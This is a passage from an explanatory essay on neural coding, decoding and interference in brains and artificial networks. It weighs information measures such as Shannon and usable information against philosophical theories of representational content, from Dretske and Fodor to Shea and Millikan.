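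Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues prefer the limited model. They argue that if the brain wasted over 99% of its information, training should keep improving performance, but thresholds usually stop falling within a few weeks. They propose testing the two models by gradually switching VIP off. This should at first improve accuracy in the unlimited model, as VIP's weight passes through the best value, but should have little effect in the limited one.

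### Mice whose neurons outperform them

Results from mice make an extremely inefficient readout seem more plausible. *High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021), the source of the large V1 recordings discussed earlier, compared a neural threshold of 0.35 degrees with a behavioural threshold of about 29 degrees from another laboratory. Information is proportional to the inverse square of the threshold, so if the two figures are comparable, the mice used about 0.015% of the information the decoder recovered.

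The information is also present in higher visual areas, where the threshold was 0.37 degrees. In a separate task, variation in V1 activity could not explain variation in the mice's choices. Stringer and colleagues concluded that downstream decoders, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit perception.

Several other studies had found a closer match between neurons and behaviour, according to *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), a news article from Janelia, the institute that ran the study. Marius Pachitariu, one of the study's leaders, suspects that those other studies recorded too few neurons. The dispute over whether information in V1 has a cap makes little difference to the comparison between neurons and behaviour, because even the cap that Le and Wei estimated, 0.26 degrees, is far below 29 degrees.

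The behavioural figure is easier to question. A mouse may do badly because it has not understood the task or does not care about the reward. Stringer and colleagues also point out that mice may use fine differences in orientation for other computations without being able to report them. The recordings show that V1 contains information missing from the mice's reports, but they do not show that the rest of the brain misses it.

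A brain may leave so much information unused because the best weights have to be very precise, while the connections between neurons change size over hours and days. Hendler, Segev and Shamir (2026), in *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning*, studied this by adding random errors to the readout's weights. Their model has varied tuning and uniform noise correlations, like Abbott and Dayan's, and its information has no cap.

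How much information the readout loses depends on how the errors in its weights change with population size. Each neuron's correct weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. If the errors shrink at the same rate and stay at 10% of a typical weight, the readout loses only about 1% of the information when the noise correlation is 0.1. If they shrink only as 1/√N and are as large as a typical weight with 100 neurons, they are ten times as large with 10,000 neurons, and the readout recovers less than 1% of the information. In that case, adding neurons eventually stops improving the readout, although the population's information keeps growing.

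Hendler and colleagues think the second case is more realistic because, with smaller errors, the neurons in the next stage of their model would all respond alike, whereas real neurons differ. But the model gives all those neurons the same correct weights, and real neurons may differ because they read different things. Artificial networks are closer to the first case because their weights stay fixed after training and rounding errors are usually small relative to each weight. If a network's next layer misses information, unstable weights are unlikely to be the reason.

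### Information relative to a readout

Shannon's mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited skill could learn from the activation. Later layers can neither increase nor reduce this amount. By this measure, the mouse's V1 contains the information whether or not the mouse can use it.

This can be a poor guide to what anyone can do with the information. An encrypted message and its public key may together determine the original text exactly, even though nobody can work it out in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed readouts. Each readout assigns probabilities to the possible values of the feature, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The usable information about feature f in activation h is

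I_V(h → f) = H_V(f | ∅) − H_V(f | h)

Here H_V(f | ∅) is the lowest average penalty that a readout in V can achieve without seeing the activation, and H_V(f | h) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing the activation. If V contains every possible readout, the result is Shannon's mutual information.

R² fits into this scheme too. If each readout in V predicts a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of h, its penalty is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information, in nats, is then the feature's variance multiplied by the best linear R².

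Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose each feature in the opposed pair, where h = f₁ − f₂, is independently on in 1% of inputs. If the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), the best linear R² for feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The Shannon information is the same in both layers because the two neurons together determine h.

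*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from vision. A model neuron responds to an edge at its preferred angle with a large positive or negative signal, depending on which side of the edge is bright. If both cases are equally common, the average response is the same at every angle, so a linear readout can't recover the angle. Squaring the response removes the sign, so the average then depends on the angle.

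One objection to usable information is that it depends on a choice of V. For a network, a natural choice, based on the architecture, is the set of functions the next layer could compute with suitable weights. But with its actual weights, the next layer may not use the feature at all.

### Information that the system uses

A stricter standard counts only information that affects what the system does. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural data, includes a measure called intersection information, which is the information in neural activity that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. The equivalent for a network would concern both the feature and the output.

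Even this can overestimate how much information is used. In the limited model of the monkey data, VIP neurons respond to the direction of movement and are correlated with the choice, but the brain barely reads them. A measure based on recordings alone could therefore attribute to VIP information that influenced the choice through MSTd.

Yang and colleagues extended the test based on choice correlations to nonlinear patterns of activity, such as the squared response in their example. If a brain reads these patterns optimally, the more informative ones should be more strongly correlated with choices, by a predictable amount. V1 recordings from monkeys were consistent with nearly optimal nonlinear decoding, so it would be wrong to generalise from the mouse results to all animals and tasks. However, *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* cites several studies, besides the mouse study,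 in which the patterns that best predicted an animal's choice differed from those that best predicted the stimulus.

### From decoding to representation

Many researchers train a decoder to recover a property from brain or network activity and, when it succeeds, conclude that the activity represents the property. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum, and they reject it. A decoder can exploit any pattern related to the property, including patterns the brain never uses. Researchers often prefer linear decoders because a neuron could plausibly compute the same weighted sum, but a linear decoder's success doesn't show that any neuron actually reads the property.

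A decoder can recover information that an artificial network has not learned to use. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that in suitable networks with random weights, a linear readout of a layer can recover whether two features are both on, for every pair of features, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. These networks have not been trained, so they have not learned to use any of these combinations.

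Defenders of decoding can reply that, given a suitable comparison, it is still evidence that the network uses a property. If a property is much easier to decode from a trained network than from a random one of the same shape, training has probably made it easier to read for a reason. And if no readout can recover anything about a property from a layer, later layers that depend only on that layer can't use the property either. This reply seems right to me, but it only makes decoding a reason to look for use, not proof of it.

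Brette (2019) makes a more general criticism in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* An experimenter who finds a neural code knows both the stimulus and the response, while the brain has only the response. The code may also depend on experimental conditions that the response does not reveal. In the opposed pair, an activation of 0 almost certainly means that both features are off if they are rarely on, but not if each is on in half of the inputs. The activation alone does not show how often the features are on.

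One answer is that an activation of 0 doesn't have to indicate whether both features are off or both are on, because learning can build the usual conditions into the weights that read it. A network trained on sparse features can safely treat 0 as "both off" because the features rarely occur together. If they start to occur together, the same weights will give wrong readings, and the network may have no way to detect the errors.

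### A feature with a linear R² of 0.5

The opposed pair shows how much the assessment of a single feature depends on the standard used. Feature 1 is on in 1% of inputs, so learning whether it is on provides 0.081 bits of information on average.

| Allowed readouts | What they recover about feature 1 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 50% of the variance |
| Weighted sum, then a ReLU | 99% of the variance |
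| Weighted sum, then conversion to a probability | 98% of the bits |
| Any readout | 99% of the variance, 98% of the bits |

If information means whatever any observer could extract, the layer carries almost all the information about feature 1, and the loss occurs in a next layer that fails to read it. If information is instead defined relative to a family of readouts, the amount depends on the family. Weighted sums can recover half of the feature's variance, while a single ReLU neuron can recover nearly all of it. The ordinary linear classifier in the third row does as well as the ideal readout.

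If only used information counts, the answer depends on whether any later layer recovers the information. Even if the next layer computes only weighted sums, it may pass h on to a later layer that applies a ReLU. In a transformer, later layers can also read the residual stream directly.

Shi and colleagues distinguish between recovering a feature's value, identifying its direction from activations, and showing that the network uses it. An R² of 0.99 supports the claim that the value can be recovered for the inputs tested. The direction can remain ambiguous, because the activations in the opposed pair are always −1, 0 or 1, which could equally come from one feature with three possible values. Showing that the network uses the feature requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the output.

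Such a test can succeed even when recovery is poor. Suppose the next layer outputs h/2, which is close to the best linear estimate of feature 1. Turning feature 1 on always raises the output by 0.5, so the feature has a causal effect. But turning feature 2 off has the same effect, and you can't tell from the output alone which feature changed. With a ReLU, turning feature 1 on raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is off and doesn't change it if feature 2 is on.

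Poor recovery of a feature may not be a defect. Suppose feature 1 is on when a review contains praise, feature 2 is on when it contains criticism, and the network only has to output the balance between them. The activation h equals that balance, so a linear next layer uses everything the task requires, although its R² for praise is only 0.5.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) directly tested whether a small trained network uses the information, as Shi and colleagues describe. The network had 50 neurons and learned to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This switch shows that the network itself reads these combinations, not just that a decoder could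 find them.

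## Does interference leave a feature's content indeterminate?

Suppose a neuron fires on every text about horses and, because of interference, on some texts about tax law. We could say that it represents horses and sometimes fires in error, or that it represents "horses or tax law" and never fires in error. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and content is indeterminate if no fact settles which of several conditions the state represents. Interference might seem to make content indeterminate, because it lets unrelated features produce the same reading. "Indeterminate" can also refer to two other effects of noise, which don't make it unclear what a state represents.

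### Uncertainty, coarseness and indeterminate content

Someone who sees an activation may be uncertain about a feature's value. In the earlier example of neurons with differential correlations, the best estimate of the stripes' angle is typically off by about 1 degree, so when the estimate is 45 degrees, the stripes may really be at 44 or 46. But it is still an estimate of the angle. If the stripes are at 44 degrees, the estimate is wrong by exactly 1 degree, and it could not be wrong by a definite amount if it had no definite content.

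Noise can also make a state coarse by reducing the number of values it can reliably convey. Suppose that a neuron's activity rises from 0 to 10 as the temperature rises from 0 to 100 degrees, and that noise shifts the activity by less than 0.5 in either direction. A reader can then distinguish at most 11 temperatures without error, spaced 10 degrees apart. The activity cannot convey whether it is 42 or 43 degrees, but it still represents temperature rather than, say, air pressure.

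A signal can be coarse without being uncertain. A warning light that is on exactly when an engine is above 90 degrees has only two states, but you can always tell from it whether the engine is above 90. A digital thermometer can show three decimal places and still be off by 2 degrees.

Content can be indeterminate without any noise at all. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses a simplified frog whose tongue darts out whenever a certain cell in its retina fires, usually because a fly is passing. Does the cell represent flies, or nutritious flying objects? Shea concludes that no fact settles this, because both descriptions explain equally well how the frog feeds itself. More cells or cleaner signals would not help, since the question would remain even if the cell fired exactly when a fly was within reach. (Shea regards this much indeterminacy as harmless in such a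 simple system.)

### Information that requires certainty

One family of theories tries to derive content from the information a state carries. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential version in a 1981 book. According to *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

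To apply this to the horse neuron, suppose that 10% of texts are about horses and, independently, 10% are about tax law. The neuron fires for every text about horses. It also fires for 20% of the texts about tax law but not horses, and for no other texts.

| Condition | Probability before | Probability given firing | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 10% | 85% | 3.1 |
| Tax law | 10% | 24% | 1.2 |
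| Horses or tax law | 19% | 100% | 2.4 |

The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises. By Dretske's definition, the firing carries the information that the text is about horses or tax law, but not that it is about horses.

Dretske gives three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a shape is red and the information that it is square, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that it is a red square. Second, information would get lost in copying. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A less than 90% likely. In a network with many layers, these losses could accumulate: ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each can reduce the overall probability to about 0.6. Third, Dretske ties information to knowledge, and someone who draws a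 ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know, before looking, that it is red.

Almost any signal could be wrong in some circumstance, but Dretske argues that a signal can still meet this standard because we always measure information against a background of stable conditions. For example, we say that a voltmeter's needle carries information about voltage, ignoring the possibility that its spring will suddenly weaken. If the network only ever processed texts about animals, we could treat the absence of tax law as such a condition. But when texts about tax law are ordinary inputs, interference from them is part of the network's normal operation, unlike a weakened spring.

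Whether a neuron's firing identifies a feature also depends on what other information the later layer has. Suppose the neuron fires for both horses and tax law. If a later layer already has a reliable signal that the text is not about tax law, the neuron's firing makes it certain that the text is about horses.

The answer also depends on whether the signal is a single reading or the whole activation. Dretske holds that information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. If the layer's other neurons determine whether the text is about horses, the whole activation carries that information even though the horse neuron alone does not. Interference therefore prevents the activation from carrying information about a feature, in Dretske's sense, only if some interference would remain after the best possible readout.

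### Information that comes in degrees

Suppes rejected the requirement of certainty in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary. Scarantino (2015) argues in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that few everyday signals could meet this requirement, even with a generous list of background conditions. A doorbell usually means that a visitor is at the door, but sometimes children ring it and run away.

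On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about any condition whose probability it changes, relative to some background data. The signal's full content is a list of these changes and the resulting probabilities. The table above is part of such a list for the horse neuron.

This content is determinate, because it describes uncertainty exactly. The problem is that it cannot be false. If the text turns out to be about tax law, the list was still correct, because it gave tax law a probability of 24%. Scarantino accepts this and presents the account as a theory of natural information, the kind smoke carries about fire, not yet as a theory of representation.

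Brian Skyrms proposed a related account in 2010. As Scarantino explains it, a signal's informational content is the list of changes in the last column, and its propositional content consists of every possibility the signal does not rule out. The horse neuron's propositional content is "horses or tax law", which again is true whenever the neuron fires.

### The disjunction problem

If a state represents everything that can produce it, it can never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this "disjunction problem" prominent in the 1980s. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a mental symbol that dogs cause but that a blow to the head could also cause. A good theory should explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

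Taking a state's content to be the condition it makes most probable worsens the problem because, as Shea points out, a state always makes "A or B" at least as probable as A. Interference adds many candidates for B, since every feature that overlaps with a readout's weights can contribute to its reading.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents whatever class of objects is most likely to cause it, as measured by mutual information, even if something else caused it this time. On this theory, the neuron represents horses rather than "horses or tax law", because the last column of the table gives 3.1 bits for horses and 2.4 for the disjunction. The disjunction has the lower figure because most texts about tax law do not make the neuron fire. When one does, the firing counts as an error.

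This result holds only if the interference is weak. If every text about tax law made the neuron fire, then "horses", "tax law" and "horses or tax law" would tie as the neuron's most informative condition. Or suppose that texts about horses made it fire 90% of the time, while texts about both tax law and farming always did, because their interference adds up. Its most informative condition would then be the combination of tax law and farming. Usher also requires that no other state carry more information about the condition, but this would rule out the combination only if some other neuron were a better sign of it. Adversarial inputs raise the same difficulty, because an attacker can design them to activate a neuron more reliably than ordinary examples of its feature do.

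Fodor's own solution relied on asymmetric dependence. A symbol means "dog" if blows to the head cause it only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it whether or not blows to the head did. This asymmetry is hard to find in the geometry of a network. The horse neuron's response to each feature is the inner product of its weights with that feature's direction. As long as the directions for horses and tax law are not parallel, a change in the weights could remove either response and keep the other. An asymmetry appears only when we ask why the neuron has these weights. If training shaped them because responding to horses improved the network's predictions, the response to tax law is a side effect.

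Even a theory that solved the disjunction problem would need to explain why the neuron represents something in the text and not something inside the network. In a deterministic network, the previous layer's activation determines whether the neuron fires, so the firing is a better sign of a certain pattern in that layer than of horses. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested 8 basic theories that define content purely by causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. None solved both this distality problem and the disjunction problem.

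Philosophers dispute whether statistics alone can explain misrepresentation. Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that they can, without appeal to what a state is for. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that informational theories do not fully account for error and need to include functions.

### Content from use

Theories based on function explain a state's content by what happens after the state occurs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the behaviour it prompts would help the listener survive. The caller is the producer and the listener who responds is the consumer. On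 this view, the call's content depends on the consumer.

A state can then be wrong most of the time and still have definite content. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, lecture notes on a 1989 paper by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, discusses animals that give warnings out of caution. Such a warning exists because of the occasions when there was danger, so it can represent danger even if most warnings are false alarms.

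Something similar could happen in a network. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a threshold flagged about 90 inactive features per input along with 50 active ones, so only about 36% of the flags were correct. If later layers still benefit from each flag because of the times its feature is active, then the flag represents that feature, even though nearly two in three flags are wrong.

The use of a state is unlikely to favour an arbitrary disjunction if, as Millikan (1990) argues in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, content depends on what explains the success of past uses. Arbitrary disjunctions are rarely good explanations. Frogs survived because their prey was food, not because it was "a fly or a pellet on a wire".

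Shea combines use with information. A component carries correlational information about a condition if its state changes the probability of that condition. Most such information is irrelevant to content, which depends on the correlation that directly explains how the system performs a task stabilised by evolution, learning or the system's own persistence. The frog's cell correlates more closely with a pattern of light on the retina than with flies. But the pattern explains how the frog catches flies only if we add that flies tend to produce it. The correlation with flies needs no such addition, so the cell represents a fly. This also offers an answer to the distality problem. Shea includes artificial networks in the account, since their correlations can develop during the same training that stabilises their behaviour.

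Shea also suggests a rough test, which is to consider which correlation, if strengthened or weakened, would most affect how well the system performs its task. Suppose that later layers use the horse neuron to predict words such as "saddle". If the neuron stopped firing for tax law, its correlation with horses would become stronger and the predictions would improve. If it fired for every text about tax law, it would become a perfect sign of "horses or tax law", but only 53% of its firings would be for texts about horses, and the predictions would get worse. The neuron therefore represents horses, and its response to tax law is an error.

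The test gives the same kind of result when interference helps, as it did when "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas". Removing the contribution from "December" would weaken the reading's correlation with "Christmas", so the network uses "December" as evidence, but the reading still represents "Christmas".

A state can even represent something it does not directly respond to. Shea imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of which, in its habitat, are held by pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants, but the water makes spawning succeed, so the frog's state represents water. By the same reasoning, a readout that responds only to mentions of Paris could represent that a text is in French, if training preserved it because it helped the network process French.

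Karen Neander defends a different functional theory, in which a state can represent only what the system can distinguish from other things. Since the frog cannot tell flies from other small, dark, moving things, its cell would represent small, dark, moving things. Shea objects that this makes failure harder to explain. A toad that moves to a place full of inedible dark specks will go hungry, and we would like to say this is because it mistakes the specks for prey. For interference, the disagreement matters most when no readout can distinguish two features.

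### Four cases

We can now compare the theories on four kinds of noise and interference, taking the whole activation as the signal.

**Differential noise.** When the earlier age-estimating network is given a photograph of a 40-year-old who looks 44, its activation carries, by Dretske's standard, the information that the person looks 44, but not that they are 44. If people never looked more than 10 years older or younger than they were, it would also carry the information that the person was between 34 and 54. On Scarantino's account, the activation raises the probability of ages around 44. Neither account determines whether the activation represents real or apparent age, but functional theories can. If training rewarded correct ages, the activation represents a real age of 44 and is wrong by 4 years. If training rewarded predicting what other people would guess, the activation represents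 an apparent age of 44 and is correct.

**Interference that a linear readout can remove.** Suppose that only feature 2 is on, with value 1, in the earlier example where untied weights returned feature 1 exactly. The tied readout returns 0.6 for feature 1, whose true value is zero. By Dretske's standard, the activation still carries that true value, even if the next layer has the wrong weights. If the next layer uses the 0.6 reading to track feature 1, functional theories count it as a mistake about feature 1, not a correct report of a mixture.

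In the opposed pair, where the activation is f₁ − f₂, only a nonlinear readout can remove the interference. Suppose again that each feature is independently on in 1% of inputs. An activation of 1 makes it certain that feature 1 is on. An activation of 0 makes it almost certain that feature 1 is off, because both features are on in only about 1 in 10,000 such cases. Dretske's standard treats these two activations differently, while on a probabilistic account the difference is tiny. On Shea's account, only information that the network uses is a candidate for content. If later layers apply a ReLU and use the result to track feature 1, a positive activation represents that feature. If they use only the balance between praise and criticism, the activation represents that balance.

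Suppose two features, each independently on in 10% of inputs, have the same direction, so the activation is f₁ + f₂. An activation of 1 carries the information that exactly one of them is on. It raises the probability of each from 10% to 50%, so the probabilities don't favor either feature. How the network uses the activation may favor one. If only feature 1 helps the network do its task, the activation represents feature 1 and is wrong whenever feature 2 produces it. If later layers benefit equally from both, the activation may represent something the two have in common, or there may be no fact about which one it represents.

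| Case | Certain given the activation | Effect on probabilities | Content from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential noise | Apparent age is 44 | Ages near 44 become likelier | Real or apparent age, depending on training |
| Linear readout removes interference | Exact value of feature 1 | The exact value becomes certain | Feature 1, if later layers track it |
| Only a nonlinear readout removes it | Feature 1 is on, if the activation is 1 | Feature 1 rises from 1% to 100% | Feature 1 or the balance |
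| Collision | Exactly one feature is on, if the activation is 1 | Each rises from 10% to 50% | One feature, something shared, or no definite answer |

The entries in the last column can't be inferred from how much interference a readout can remove, because two layers with the same activations and noise can have different contents if later layers use them differently. Eliasmith (2005) gives use a role in a mostly statistical theory by making content depend on both statistical dependence and the decoders that transform a neural representation at the next stage.

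### Does information-limiting noise make content indeterminate?

One could argue that information-limiting noise makes a feature's content objectively indeterminate, because no readout can remove it. On the same view, other noise would make content indeterminate only relative to a particular reader, since a better readout can remove it.

The age example counts against the first half of this idea. The noise there is differential, but if training rewarded correct ages, the activation definitely represents age, and we can state exactly how wrong it is.

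Content can also be indeterminate without limiting noise. Suppose two features always have the same value in training, such as whether a text mentions a certain town and whether it mentions that town's only river. Interference between them adds no noise, so a readout can recover both perfectly. But because their values always match, the network's past success may not determine which one a state represents, just as a frog's past success in catching food may not determine whether its state represents flies or nutritious flying objects.

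The second half of the idea depends on "relative to a reader" being the opposite of "objective", but Scarantino argues that information can be relative to background data and still be objective. Scarantino quotes Dretske's comparison with weight: people weigh less on the moon than on Earth, but that does not make weight subjective. How much of a feature's variance a given kind of readout can recover is likewise an objective fact.

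A more serious doubt is whether content itself is objective. In his replies to reviewers, Shea reports Frances Egan's argument that his theory contains an unacknowledged pragmatic element, so that content depends partly on what researchers want to explain. Shea maintains that content depends on causal relations that exist regardless of anyone's interests. If Egan is right, her conclusion applies to noisy and noiseless states alike.

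The main objection to linking noise with indeterminate content is that how accurately a state tracks something, such as age, is a separate question from whether the state represents it at all. The cases above support this objection, since each kind of failure occurs without the other.

A defender of the link could reply that content includes a value as well as a subject. An activation represents an age of 44, not just age. If the typical error is 4 years, what makes the content 44 rather than 44.1? A network whose estimates were all 0.1 years too high would have an average squared error of 16.01 instead of 16, so it would succeed almost equally often. With this much noise, the difference seems too small for success to determine which value the activation represents.

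This reply overlooks the fact that training uses many photographs. Differential noise can average out across inputs even though it does not average out across neurons. Over 10,000 photographs with independent errors, the average error is typically within 0.04 years of its true value, which is close enough to reveal a bias of 0.1 years. The general relation between activations and ages can therefore be quite precise even when noise makes each estimate imprecise. If training is too short to settle such small differences, any noise of the same size will leave them unsettled, whether or not adding neurons could remove it.

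Interference gives the defender of indeterminacy a better argument than differential noise does. The rival explanations of a reading can be as different as horses and tax law, whereas under differential noise they are both values of the same feature, such as the ages 40 and 44. A loss of precision about one feature therefore looks like a switch to representing another. In a collision, no readout can separate the two explanations, and on Neander's theory the content would then be something both features share.

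On theories like Shea's, though, even a collision need not leave content indeterminate. The frog's cell responds in the same way to a fly and to a pellet on a wire, so a later stage that depends only on that cell cannot distinguish them. Shea still counts the pellet as a mistake, because flies, not pellets, explain why frogs have the cell. But a collision does prevent later layers from using the two features separately. They receive the same activation in both cases and have to treat the cases alike, so the layer cannot represent one feature in the first case and the other in the second. If a nonlinear readout could tell the cases apart, further training could still give each its own use, and therefore its own content.
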